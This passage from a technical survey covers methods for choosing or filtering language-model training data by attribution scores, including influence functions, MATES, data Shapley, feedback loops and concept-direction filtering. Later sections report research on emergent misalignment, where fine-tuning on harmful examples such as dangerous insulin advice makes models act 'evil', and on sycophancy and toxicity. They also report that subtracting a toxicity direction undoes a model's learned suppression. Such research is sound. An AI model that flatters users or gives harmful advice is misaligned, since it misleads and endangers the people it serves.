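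These findings weaken the claim by Xia and colleagues that LESS identifies the reasoning a task needs. In their best-known example, LESS matched a Bengali query with an English example of the same task, but the two probably also had the same answer format, so either the task or the format could explain the match. However, Kim and colleagues did not train any models, and they acknowledge that data in the right format often does raise benchmark scores. A model that has to answer with a letter benefits from practising that format. Selecting for format is a problem only if the developer wants to improve the underlying skill, or if the pool's most useful examples are in another format.

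The wording of the instructions is harder to defend as a basis for selection. In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) wrote five versions of each query set. The GSM8K versions have the same problems and answers, but one begins "Solve the math problem below" and labels the answer as a solution, while another begins "Here is a math problem, give the answer". They selected the top 5% of the pool with each version and measured the overlap between each pair of selections as the number of examples in both divided by the number in either. The table gives the average overlap for LESS, TracIn and their own method, CIGA.

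| Model | Target | LESS | TracIn | CIGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | TydiQA | 41.4% | 36.8% | 42.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | MMLU | 62.2% | 58.5% | 76.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | BBH | 68.9% | 69.9% | 71.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | GSM8K | 46.1% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | HellaSwag | 22.6% | 28.2% | 49.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | Average | 48.2% | 49.1% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | TydiQA | 62.8% | 37.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | MMLU | 57.0% | 55.5% | 68.1% |
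| Qwen3-4B | BBH | 48.6% | 50.6% | 67.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 13.3% | 17.8% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | HellaSwag | 18.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Average | 40.0% | 35.7% | 48.7% |

Two selections of equal size with an overlap of 48% share about 65% of their examples, so the overlap is better than it sounds. But for GSM8K with Qwen3-4B, LESS's overlap was 13%, so only 23% of the examples stayed the same, compared with the 5% that two random selections would share.

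Some versions change slightly more than the wording. One for MMLU leaves out the subject, and one for BBH leaves out the task description. But overlap was fairly high for those two targets, so the omissions cannot explain the low overlap for GSM8K and HellaSwag.

The overlap figures only compare which examples were selected. If the pool has many interchangeable examples, two sets with little in common may train equally good models, just as LESSER and LESS ranked examples differently but gave similar results. An unstable selection is still a poor explanation of what the model needs, because it depends partly on how an instruction is phrased.

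CIGA first looks for a layer of the network where the wording matters less. For each layer $l$, Gu and colleagues calculate the average norm of the step that Adam would take on the query examples, and the spread of those steps across the five versions. They express both as standard deviations from the average layer, written $\hat\mu_l$ and $\hat\sigma_l$, and choose the layer with the highest value of

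$$S_l=\hat\mu_l-0.7\,\hat\sigma_l$$

The chosen layer was always near the middle of the network. CIGA ranks the candidates by gradient similarity in that layer alone, then combines this ranking with a second one based on the similarity of the texts' meanings, as measured by a separate embedding model. With $R_g$ and $R_s$ for a candidate's two ranks, the combined score is

$$\frac{1-\beta}{60+R_g}+\frac{\beta}{60+R_s}$$

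The weight $\beta$ is larger for tasks in which wording has a large effect on the gradients relative to the effect of content. If $\beta$ is 0.5, a candidate ranked 50th on both lists scores 0.0091, which is higher than the 0.0087 for a candidate ranked 1st by gradient and 1,000th by meaning.

Most of the gain in stability came from choosing the layer, which raised the average overlap to 56.4% and 47.0% without the second ranking. These figures may be a little high. The paper describes only one set of five wordings per task, so Gu and colleagues probably measured the overlap on the same wordings they used to choose the layer.

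They also trained both models on the selected data. Averaged over the five benchmarks, Llama-2-7B scored 45.7 with random data, 46.4 with LESS and 47.8 with CIGA. Qwen3-4B scored 72.4, 73.0 and 73.4 respectively, and CIGA's advantage over LESS on that model was not statistically significant. About half of CIGA's improvement over LESS on Llama-2-7B came from the choice of layer and half from comparing meanings rather than wording. CIGA's TydiQA result also depends on the 0.7 in the formula, which Gu and colleagues chose using that benchmark. With 0.4, CIGA would have scored 54.3 there, slightly below LESS.

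CIGA doesn't address the bias that Kim and colleagues found. The five versions have different instructions but the same answer format, so a layer that is stable across them may still give higher scores to candidates in the target's format.

### Mislabelled and difficult examples

Some methods score training examples without a query set by using each example as its own query. This score, called self-influence, measures how strongly the example affects the model. For an example with gradient $g$, it is $g^\top H^{-1} g$, where $H$ is the Hessian, or the squared norm of $g$ without the Hessian.

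At the end of training, a model fits most correct examples well, and their gradients are close to zero. Vo, Nguyen and Gupta (2026), in *TAKE*, point out that noisy examples then dominate the ranking, which they call hard-sample bias. Suppose a two-class classifier gives a probability of 99% to the label of a correctly labelled film review, and 1% to the label of a mislabelled one. The size of each gradient is proportional to one minus the label's probability, so the mislabelled review's gradient is 99 times as large if the reviews are otherwise alike. Without the Hessian, self-influence is the squared length of the gradient, so the mislabelled review's is about 9,800 times as large. The score is therefore useful for finding faulty labels but a poor guide to choosing training data.

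Vo and colleagues also prove a version that includes the Hessian. If clean examples have gradients with norms of at most $\varepsilon$ and noisy ones have norms of at least $\delta$, the average self-influence of the noisy examples exceeds that of the clean ones by at least

$$\frac{\delta^2-c\,\varepsilon^2}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction, and $c$ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. The bound guarantees a bias only if $\delta/\varepsilon$ is greater than $\sqrt{c}$. Vo and colleagues call this condition mild, but if $c$ is 10,000, the gradients of noisy examples would need to be more than 100 times as large, and the mislabelled review would fall just short of that.

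Their correction uses checkpoints from the whole of training. An example's weight is the sum over checkpoints of one divided by its gradient norm, with early checkpoints counting more, so examples that the model learns early and retains get a high weight. Vo and colleagues used the weights to decide which parts of a dataset a very small set of generated texts should represent, and trained BERT on that set. On AG News, which tests sorting news stories by topic, accuracy was 80.9% with equal weights, 78.3% with weights from the last checkpoint alone and 86.5% with weights from the whole of training. On a test of recognising duplicate questions, the figures were 63.7%, 62.2% and 66.3%.

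The correction changed the trained models, but the experiment doesn't directly test hard-sample bias. The weights from the last checkpoint were also one divided by the gradient norm, so they favoured examples with small gradients, not large ones. Vo and colleagues say these weights did badly because the model has memorised the noisy examples by the end of training, which makes their gradients small. But their proof assumes that noisy examples still have large gradients at that point, and both cannot be true of the same checkpoint. The results support using the whole of training instead of its end, but they don't measure how much a developer would lose by choosing the examples with the highest self-influence.

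Selection with a query set is less prone to this bias, because a large gradient raises the dot product only if it points in a helpful direction, and the cosine ignores its size. Favouring examples with small gradients can pass over correct examples that the model has not yet learnt, since their gradients are large too. Mindermann and colleagues' method is meant to separate these examples from noise by selecting points that are both learnable and not yet learnt.

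## Scoring again during training: how feedback loops arise

In the methods described so far, the developer fixes the dataset before the final training run. A developer can also score the pool again during training and use the newest scores to choose what the model trains on next. This creates a feedback loop, because the selected data change the model and so change the candidates' next scores. The loop can correct a bias or compound it, depending on how the scores respond to training and where each round's candidates come from.

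### The circularity in LESS

Xia and colleagues faced a circular dependency when they designed LESS. The selection depends on the scores, but after the first epoch, the checkpoints needed for scoring depend on the selected data. Adam makes this worse because its running averages come from the gradients of earlier training data.

The warm-up on random data avoids the feedback loop because no earlier selection can affect the scores. *QAQ* (2026), a method for selecting synthetic programming instructions, uses a different kind of score but makes a similar argument that a score computed once before training cannot reinforce itself. QAQ's ranking also stayed much the same after fine-tuning, with a rank correlation above 0.9.

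The selected examples can change during training even when the ranking of candidates stays nearly the same. In *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026) used LESS-style candidate gradients from step 80 of a warm-up run to predict the scores at step 120. The old and new scores had a rank correlation between 0.952 and 0.991, but the old top 10% omitted 10% to 22% of the new top 10%. Recomputing the gradients for only the 30% of candidates with the highest old scores recovered the new top 10% exactly. Both checkpoints came from training on random data, so the drift was due to training in general and not to a feedback loop.

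### MATES: probe, refit, sample, train

Yu, Das and Xiong (2024), in *MATES*, accepted the circularity and rescored the pool during pretraining. They trained models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters on C4 for 50,000 steps, using randomly selected data for the first 10,000. From then on, they repeated four operations every 10,000 steps.

The first is to probe the current model $M$ with a sample of held-out documents, 80,000 the first time and 20,000 in later rounds. For each document $x$, the developer takes one training step on it and measures how far the loss $L$ on a query set from LAMBADA falls:

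$$I(x)=L(M)-L(M_x)$$

Here $M_x$ is the model after that step. Each probe starts from the same model $M$, so the probes don't affect one another.

Probing every document in the pool would take too much computation, so the developer trains a small language model, BERT-base, to predict the measured influence from a document's text. Each round, training starts from the previous round's version of this small model, and the updated model then scores the whole pool.

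The third operation samples 20% of the pool, using the scores as weights. The developer divides each score by a temperature $\tau$, adds random noise from a Gumbel distribution and keeps the documents with the highest totals. This is equivalent to drawing documents one at a time without replacement, with chances proportional to $e^{\text{score}/\tau}$. At a temperature of 1, a document that scores 2 is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn next as one that scores 1. At a temperature of 0, the rule becomes top-k selection.

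Finally, the main model trains on the sample for 10,000 steps, and the next round begins. Each round samples from the whole pool, so a document left out of one round can be selected in a later one.

The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks and the total computation, including selection. SemDeDup removes documents with nearly the same meaning, and QuRating uses quality ratings derived from a larger language model.

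| Selection | Accuracy, 410 million parameters | Computation ($10^{19}$ operations) | Accuracy, 1 billion parameters | Computation ($10^{19}$ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.5% | 6.35 | 46.4% | 17.67 |
| LESS | 44.6% | 246.35 | – | – |
| DsDm | 44.9% | 10.72 | 46.7% | 22.04 |
| SemDeDup | 45.2% | 7.81 | 47.1% | 19.13 |
| QuRating | 45.2% | 26.35 | 46.9% | 37.67 |
| MATES | 45.8% | 8.11 | 47.5% | 19.97 |

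MATES gained 1.3 and 1.1 percentage points over random selection. Judging by the standard errors for the individual tests, the choice of test questions alone could shift such a difference by about 0.6 points, so the gains are probably real but not large. The larger model did better with MATES than with random data on all nine tests, and it matched the accuracy of random selection with 43% of the total computation.

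Refitting the scorer seems to help. Scorers fitted once, to a model trained on random data, never reached a correlation of 0.5 with the influence measured during training, while the refitted scorer reached about 0.7 by step 40,000. Models trained on data the fixed scorers selected also did worse. Refitting more often than every 10,000 steps brought no further gain.

The noise may help too. Yu and colleagues varied the temperature over the last 10,000 steps of the smaller model's training. Average accuracy was 45.8% at a temperature of 1, 45.2% without noise and 45.0% at a temperature of 2. They attribute the lower score without noise to reduced diversity, although this 0.6-point difference is no larger than the likely sampling error.

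### In-run Data Shapley

MATES measures influence in separate probes. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, instead compute scores from the training steps themselves. For each step, they define the value of any subset of the batch as how much the query loss would have fallen if the model had taken the step on that subset alone. They calculate each example's Shapley value for that step, then add up its values over the run.

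For a general utility function, this would require trying every subset. A single step is small enough to approximate with a short expansion, which gives an exact formula. With $g_q$ for the query gradient, $g_z$ for the example's gradient, $H_q$ for the Hessian of the query loss and $B_t$ for the batch, the value at step $t$ is

$$\phi_t(z)=\eta_t\,g_q\cdot g_z-\frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\,g_z^\top H_q\sum_{j\in B_t}g_j$$

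With this sign convention, helpful examples score high. The first term is the dot product that the idealised version of TracIn adds up. The second term lowers the scores of examples that push the model in the same direction as the rest of the batch. In the earlier example of two copies that together overshoot the best parameter value, the first term alone gives each copy a score of 6. The full formula gives each copy 2, and these scores add up to 4, the actual fall in loss.

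The method avoids computing a separate gradient for every example. In a simple layer of a network, an example's gradient is the outer product of the layer's input $a$ and an error signal $\delta$, both of which ordinary training already computes. The dot product of two such gradients is therefore

$$(a_1\cdot a_2)(\delta_1\cdot\delta_2)$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this shortcut replaces a dot product of a million numbers with two dot products of a thousand numbers each. Training then runs at close to normal speed if the developer uses only the first term, and at about half speed if they use both terms.

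Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, on about 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection that its makers had already filtered. About 16% of the texts had negative scores. A second model, trained without these texts, needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss. This reduction excludes the first run, which produced the scores. The experiment also tested removing harmful data, and individual scores are better suited to that than to choosing among good examples.

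The values can guide selection during a run only if the query set exists before training starts. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* also notes this limitation. If the query set arrives later, Wang and colleagues suggest approximating the values from saved checkpoints. Su and colleagues mention a related method, GREATS, which uses the same shortcut to select data during training.

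The original formula assumes plain gradient descent. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that its values correlated with true contributions at only about 0.11 under Adam, although the paper also gives a figure of 0.74. Their version for Adam had a correlation above 0.99 and kept about 95% of normal training speed. When they tested whether each version could find the source of a partly copied passage, the original ranked the source 166th on average and the Adam version ranked it about 3rd. Wang and colleagues had reported that the original ranked it first, so the size of the advantage may depend on the set-up.

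### Loops that damp and loops that amplify

As a model learns a skill, the gradients of examples that teach it tend to shrink. Suppose a candidate and a query both depend on the same skill, and each gradient is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct answer. If training raises that probability from 50% to 90% for both, each gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and their dot product falls from 0.25 to 0.01, so other candidates now rank above this one. This feedback loop is damping because selecting a group of examples lowers that group's priority in the next round.

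A cosine score removes much of this damping, because the candidate in the example would keep the same score as long as both gradients kept their directions. A developer who recomputed LESS scores throughout training would therefore get less damping than one who used the dot product or the measured fall in loss.

The available observations fit damping but don't prove it. In a case study, Yu and colleagues ranked 80,000 documents by influence at several points in training. A narrative about the biblical David ranked first at step 10,000 and 6,377th at step 20,000. A Wikipedia passage about American football ranked second at step 20,000 and about 23,000th by step 30,000. Wang and colleagues used a mathematical text as the query and found that general web pages helped at first, soon became harmful on average, then had almost no effect. The stage of training alone could explain these changes,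 whatever data the developer had selected.

An amplifying loop would arise if training on a group of examples raised that group's later scores. For example, a model that has seen many proofs may learn more from the next proof than a model that has seen few. If proofs score slightly higher at first, the selection includes more of them, the model gets better at learning from them, and their scores rise again. The opposite effect can occur later in the same run, since the model may gain less from each new proof as it masters them.

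### How a small bias compounds

Suppose the pool contains two groups of equal size and value, and the scores favour one of them. Each round of selection multiplies the odds of the favoured group by 1.2. If every round selects from what the last round kept, the odds $r_t$ after round $t$ follow

$$r_{t+1}=1.2\,r_t$$

The odds start at 1 and reach $1.2^{10}$, or about 6.2, after ten rounds, so the favoured group's share rises to 6.2/7.2, or about 86%. If every round instead draws from the original pool, the odds are 1.2 each time and the share stays near 55%.

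*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes an extreme form of the first case for institutions that select people, where one group may disappear from the candidate pool. Top-k selection can remove a whole group of training examples in a single round. Su and colleagues built a pool of 5,000 GSM8K problems and 5,000 general instructions, with GSM8K as the target. Plain top-k selection of 1,000 examples took no general instructions, and the resulting model scored 13 points below one trained on random data. Their method, with quotas for source and length, scored 12 points above random. In a loop without quotas, the general instructions could return only if the next round selected from the original pool again.

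Drawing afresh prevents compounding through the pool, but the model itself can still carry a bias forward. A simple way to include this is to let the scores respond to the last selection:

$$r_{t+1}=1.2\,r_t^{\,\beta}$$

The exponent $\beta$ measures how strongly one round's imbalance affects the next. It is 0 if the scores don't respond to the selection, positive in an amplifying loop and negative in a damping one. If each round selects only from the examples chosen in the previous round, and the bias doesn't change, then $\beta=1$.

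| Value of $\beta$ | Share after 1 round | Share after 5 rounds | Share after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 54.5% | 53.1% | 53.0% |
| 0 | 54.5% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 54.5% | 58.7% | 59.0% |
| 0.9 | 54.5% | 67.8% | 76.6% |
| 1 | 54.5% | 71.3% | 86.1% |

An amplifying loop can stabilise. With $\beta=0.5$, the share levels off at 59%, which a developer might tolerate, but with $\beta=1$ it keeps rising towards 100%, even though each round adds only a small bias.

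No published study appears to have measured an amplifying loop driven by attribution scores. MATES has a suitable set-up, but Yu and colleagues did not test whether selecting a kind of document raised its later scores. Such a test would compare scores for the same documents from two models at the same stage of training, one trained on selected data and one on random data. Matlin and colleagues propose a loop in which the developer tries a data change on a limited scale before a larger run, but report no experiments.

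### Selection bias and model collapse

The closest theory concerns model collapse, the loss of variety that can occur when models train repeatedly on synthetic data from earlier models. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a developer also filters that data for similarity to a target.

They start from an earlier result. If a model fits a normal distribution to all the data so far, generates new samples from it and adds them to the data, the variance stays above zero on average. With 200 samples per round, about 99% of it remains in the long run. Qiao and colleagues then keep only the new samples closest to a fixed target. They prove that the mean moves to the target and the variance $V_t$ shrinks to zero, no more slowly than a power law:

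$$V_t=O(t^{-\psi})$$

The exponent $\psi$ depends on the selection rule. For example, suppose the data have one dimension, the mean is already at the target, and each round keeps the half of the samples closest to the target. These have 14% of the variance of the distribution they came from, which gives $\psi\approx0.86$. The variance then falls by a factor of about seven each time the number of rounds grows tenfold. It falls even though the old data stay in the pool, because the narrower samples added each round eventually outnumber them.

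In each round of the experiments, an image generator produced four times as many candidates as were kept. When one existing selection method used only photographs of aeroplanes as its reference, aeroplanes quickly came to dominate the training data. In the main comparison, the reference images were divided unevenly among ten parties. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance after ten rounds. This distance measures how much the generated images differ from real ones, so lower is better.

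| Selection | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 106 | 95 | 96 |
| K-means | 102 | 89 | 87 |
| CenterMatch | 116 | 111 | 87 |
| CovMatch | 115 | 131 | 92 |
| Combined references from all parties | 71 | 65 | 69 |

Qiao and colleagues conclude that existing selection methods do worse than random selection when the reference is skewed. In the table, CenterMatch and CovMatch do worse than random selection on the two datasets of varied objects, but K-means does not, and no method does worse on CelebA, which contains only faces. With representative references, the existing methods reduced collapse. The method that combined all the parties' references did best throughout, which supports the view that a narrow reference causes much of the damage.

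A skewed query set could similarly push attribution-based selection in one direction. But Qiao and colleagues used similarity scores, with candidates generated by the model itself. If the generator stops producing lorries, later rounds cannot select any, whereas a fixed pool of real documents still contains whatever earlier rounds did not select.

Repeated training on synthetic data doesn't always amplify a bias either. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that repeatedly fine-tuning models on model-generated data mostly left their traits unchanged or weakened them. When a trait did grow, the output usually got worse too, and changing only the random seed generally removed the effect. The exception was repeated preference training, which pushed each model towards its predecessor's behaviour and away from the original model's.

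### Importance weighting

If selection over-represents a group, the developer can give its examples less weight in training. Suppose a pool has two groups of 100 examples, and the developer selects each example with a probability of 30% in the first group and 10% in the second. The selection will contain about 30 examples from the first group and 10 from the second. Dividing each example's weight by its selection probability gives both groups a total weight of about 100. As *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) explains, this correction is exact on average because the developer knows the probabilities.

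Drawing without replacement requires a different formula, because each draw changes the chances of the next. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived one for choosing which examples to label. If the developer draws $M$ examples from a pool of $N$, and $q_m$ is the probability of the $m$-th draw given the earlier ones, its weight is

$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right)$$

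Suppose the developer draws 100 examples from a pool of 1,000. If the first example drawn was twice as likely to be chosen as in a random draw, its weight is 0.55. If it was half as likely as in a random draw, its weight is 1.90. Random selection gives every example a weight of 1.

The correction is exact only if every candidate has some chance of selection. Top-k selection gives most candidates no chance, and weighting cannot restore an example that was not selected. The noise in MATES gives every candidate a chance, as does choosing a small share of the data at random. When each round selects from the previous round's selection, the probabilities multiply. After ten rounds at odds of 1.2 in favour of one group, an example from the other group would need 6.2 times the weight of one from the favoured group.

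Removing the bias doesn't always improve the model. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the weights made linear regression more accurate, but neural networks for classifying images did about as well or slightly worse with them. The selected examples were unusually hard, so the unweighted training loss overestimated the loss on the whole pool. Overfitting pushed the estimate down, because a network does better on its training examples than on new ones. The two errors partly cancelled, and the weights removed this benefit by correcting only the first.

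Weighting also restores the balance of the original pool, which may not be what the developer wants. A developer who selects mathematics problems to improve a model's mathematics would undo the selection by giving those problems less weight. Weighting makes more sense for an unintended imbalance, such as a preference for short answers.

*Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision* (Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon, 2023) shows that biased selection can beat unbiased selection even when the goal is to do well on the whole population. When the model has few parameters relative to the amount of data, its error is roughly inversely proportional to the curvature of the expected loss. Biased selection can increase this curvature, while unbiased selection leaves it unchanged.

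Fitting a line through the origin shows why. Suppose half the pool has $x=1$ and half has $x=3$, and the noise in $y$ has a variance of 1. With 100 random examples, the estimated slope has a variance of 0.0020. If the developer picks 90 examples with $x=3$ and 10 with $x=1$, the variance falls to 0.0012, because points further from zero determine the slope more precisely. Reweighting the sample so that the two groups count equally brings the variance back to 0.0020. The biased sample is better here because the same line fits both groups. If the true relation were curved, the biased sample would pull the fitted line towards the points at $x=3$.

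In an image classification experiment, Kolossov and colleagues got a lower error by training on a well-chosen part of the data than by training on all of it. But they also found that selection based on influence functions, which favours hard examples, was often not the best choice. Sometimes it worked better to favour hard examples more strongly, or to favour easy ones instead. Their theory covers a single round of selection, so it supports accepting a useful bias once but not letting it compound over many rounds.

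## Using concepts inside the model to filter training data

Solved problems work well as a query set when a developer wants better benchmark scores. But a handful of sample answers cannot define a trait the developer wants to keep out of a model, such as flattery or a readiness to give harmful advice. Scores based on a few answers tend to favour training examples that share the answers' wording. Researchers have therefore tried defining the target by a concept direction inside the model, or by the contrast between two large sets of text. Both approaches can find data that strengthen a trait, but removing those data does not always remove the trait.

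### From the query loss to a concept direction

When a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token, called activations. A concept direction is a list of the same length that points towards the activations typical of some trait. A common kind is the persona vector, introduced by Chen and colleagues in 2025. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), finding one requires only a description of the trait in ordinary language. The method subtracts the average activations without the trait from the average activations with it. If flattering responses have average activations of (3, 1) and other responses (1, 1), the direction is (2, 0). The dot product of a text's activations with this direction, called the projection, measures how strongly the text shows the trait.

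Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, put a concept direction in the place of the query loss in the influence function. Let $a(x)$ be the activations at one layer for a test input $x$, and $v$ the direction. The strength of the trait is then $f_v(x)=v\cdot a(x)$, and giving a training example $z$ more weight changes it at the rate

$$\mathcal{I}_v(z)=-\nabla_\theta f_v(x)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

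A high score means that $z$ strengthens the trait. (The paper drops the minus sign during its derivation, which would reverse the ranking.)

This formula needs as much computation as a standard influence function, so Kowal and colleagues simplify it in steps. They first replace the Hessian $H$ with the identity matrix, which leaves a dot product of two gradients. Both gradients pass through the layer's activations. With $J_x$ and $J_z$ for the derivatives of the activations with respect to the parameters, the chain rule gives

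$$\nabla_\theta f_v(x)=J_x^\top v,\qquad \nabla_\theta L(z)=J_z^\top\,\nabla_a L(z)$$

The score becomes $-v^\top J_xJ_z^\top\,\nabla_a L(z)$. The product $J_xJ_z^\top$ describes how much an update from the training example carries over to the test input. If we also replace this product with the identity matrix, the score simplifies to $-v\cdot\nabla_a L(z)$, which no longer depends on the test input.

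The negative gradient in this expression is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training answer more likely. Kowal and colleagues approximate it by the gap between the activations for the training answer $y$ and those for the model's own answer $y'$ to the same prompt $p$. The result is the projection difference, a score from the persona-vectors work:

$$v\cdot\big[a(p,y)-a(p,y')\big]$$

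Leaving out the model's own answer gives the plain projection, $v\cdot a(p,y)$, which the paper calls Vector Filter.

Suppose the direction represents "evil". One training example answers a history question about torture. Its answer has a projection of 5, but the model's own answer would have a projection of 4.8. Another example recommends theft in response to a question about saving money. Its answer has a projection of 3, while the model's own answer would have a projection of 0. Ranking by projection alone puts the history example first. The projection differences are 0.2 and 3, so ranking by difference correctly puts the theft example first, since that is the one that would change the model.

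Kowal and colleagues call both scores first-order approximations of Concept Influence. That description is too strong, because neither matrix is guaranteed to be close to the identity and the last step is an argument by analogy. The case for the simplified scores therefore depends on how well they work in practice.

### Filtering and retraining

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They used four fine-tuning sets, each half harmless and half harmful. The harmful halves contained extreme opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and wrong solutions to GSM8K problems. One medical answer suggests that a diabetic skip every third dose of insulin. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each set, scored every example and retrained the model on subsets chosen by rank.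 Another language model then rated the retrained models' answers for "evil" on a scale from 0 to 100.

Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the rating in every setting. Training on only the top 10% to 20% often made the model more evil than training on the whole set. For insecure code, the full set gave a score of about 1%, while Kowal and colleagues report about 10% for the selected subset. A developer who tested only the model trained on the full set might have considered the data nearly harmless. The subset concentrates the worst examples and also leaves out most of the harmless ones. Training on the harmful half alone would help show which difference matters more.

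Concept Influence did better than standard influence functions on all four sets. The two projection scores also beat influence functions when the training data resembled the evaluation questions, as the opinions and medical advice did. They did worse on the faulty arithmetic, where plain projection sometimes failed entirely to identify the harmful examples, probably because a wrong sum doesn't look evil, even if training on many of them makes a model behave worse elsewhere.

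The gradient-based scores also had an advantage in this comparison because their queries were the fine-tuned model's most evil answers to the evaluation questions, whereas the projections used only the model before fine-tuning. This extra information may explain some of the gradient-based scores' success on unfamiliar data. The ranking of methods also changed with the trait. For sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, projection difference was best on the opinions and medical advice. Qwen already had a sycophancy score of about 5%, and Kowal and colleagues suggest that subtracting the model's own answer helps to isolate the examples that would increase sycophancy.

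The table shows how long each method took to score 1,000 examples and how long it would take, at the same rate, to score 270,000, the size of the pool used for LESS.

| Method | 1,000 examples | 270,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain projection | 57 seconds | 4 hours |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds | 11 hours |
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds | 87 hours |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds | 88 hours |

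The last two runtimes don't include computing the inverse Hessian. Projection difference is slower than plain projection because the model has to generate its own answer to every prompt.

Kowal and colleagues also filtered ordinary data, the English part of a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all of it raised a score for multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67, and the evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% with the lowest plain projections gave the same conversation score and an evil score of 0.8. This was the best result of any method, even though plain projections take the least computation. But there was little harm to prevent, since the full data raised the evil score by less than two points out of 100.

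### Scoring tokens instead of documents

*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) targeted toxic language during pretraining. The researchers first used standard influence functions to score each document in a billion-token sample of web text by its average influence on toxic completions. In the deletion experiment that Matlin and colleagues describe, which used Pythia-160M, deleting a tenth of the documents barely reduced toxicity. Deleting half reduced it more, but raised perplexity on ordinary text by 21% and lowered accuracy on LAMBADA by 13%.

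Each document had up to 2,048 tokens, and its score was the sum of its tokens' scores. Suppose a document has 20 abusive tokens that score 4 each and 1,980 ordinary ones that score −0.03 each. Its total is about 21. A harmless document of 2,000 tokens that score 0.02 each has a total of 40, so it ranks higher and the developer deletes it first. Deleting the abusive document also removes 1,980 tokens of useful text.

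IF-Guide, the method Coalson and colleagues developed in response, scores each token separately. It also uses a second query set of non-toxic completions, because common tokens such as "the" and punctuation marks often had a high influence on toxic ones. With $g_{\text{tox}}$ and $g_{\text{safe}}$ for the average gradients of the log-probability of the two kinds of completion, the score of token $j$ in document $i$ is

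$$S_{ij}=-\,(g_{\text{tox}}-g_{\text{safe}})^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x_{ij})$$

A persona vector relies on the same kind of contrast, but takes the difference between average activations instead of average gradients.

Simply taking the highest-scoring tokens did not work. IF-Guide therefore ranks documents by how many of their tokens are in the top 1% and by the sum of those tokens' scores. It goes down this list and selects the high-scoring tokens, along with one neighbour on each side, until it has 2% of all the tokens. The model then trains on the whole collection with a modified loss. If $T$ is the set of selected tokens in a document and $p_j$ the probability the model gives to token $j$, the loss is

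$$-\sum_{j\notin T}\log p_j+\lambda\sum_{j\in T}\log p_j$$

With $\lambda=0$, the selected tokens stay in the model's context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Coalson and colleagues chose $\lambda=1$, which trains the model to assign those tokens lower probability.

Toxicity was measured by generating 25 completions for each prompt and counting the prompts for which a classifier rated at least one completion toxic. The table gives the results for Pythia-1B. DPO fine-tunes the finished model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and RAD uses a second model to steer each word the first one generates.

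| Method | Prompts with a toxic completion | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 18.7 | 50.9% |
| Removing documents with banned words | 44.8% | 18.5 | 49.8% |
| Removing documents a classifier rates toxic | 35.7% | 18.6 | 49.1% |
| DPO | 43.3% | 19.1 | 54.4% |
| RAD | 13.8% | – | 52.2% |
| IF-Guide | 6.5% | 22.2 | 46.4% |

Across four models, IF-Guide cut the share of such prompts by a factor of 7 to 10. The loss of fluency varied by model. Perplexity rose by only 4% for Pythia-160M, far less than when Coalson and colleagues deleted half the documents, but by 19% for Pythia-1B and 29% for Llama-3.2-1B. They suspect that the increases were greater for the larger models because the training set was small. Using the method to continue training an existing model cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 8 and raised perplexity by about 0.5% at most.

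In an experiment with Pythia-410M, 57.5% of prompts led to a toxic completion without any intervention. Excluding the selected tokens from the loss reduced this to 26% and left perplexity unchanged, while removing whole documents with the classifier reduced it only to 33%. Penalising the selected tokens as well reduced it to 9%. Nearly two thirds of the improvement therefore came from excluding the tokens, and the rest from penalising them. The experiments do not fully isolate the effect of scoring tokens, since IF-Guide also added the non-toxic query set and the ranking of documents.

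The results were also sensitive to the settings. With one neighbour on each side, 9% of prompts led to a toxic completion, compared with 43% with no neighbours and 45% with two. Coalson and colleagues think the wider window takes in too much harmless text. A penalty stronger than $\lambda=1$ made the models repeat tokens endlessly.

Coalson and colleagues used the same classifier, Detoxify, to select the toxic queries and to score the results, so the main figures may overstate the method's benefit. They repeated the evaluation with a different classifier, trained to detect implicit toxicity such as stereotyping. With that classifier, the share of Pythia-1B's outputs rated toxic fell from 56% to 23%, a 2.4-fold reduction, compared with 9-fold under Detoxify. IF-Guide still did better than the other methods in the table.

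The IF-Guide paper also claims that the method prevents a model from learning toxic concepts at all, but one of its experiments suggests otherwise. The experiment used a toxicity direction computed in the final layer of the trained Pythia-1B. Adding this direction to the activations changed nothing, but subtracting it gave a toxic completion for every prompt. The model seems to have learnt to suppress toxic language, and changing its activations can undo that suppression.

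### What a direction leaves out

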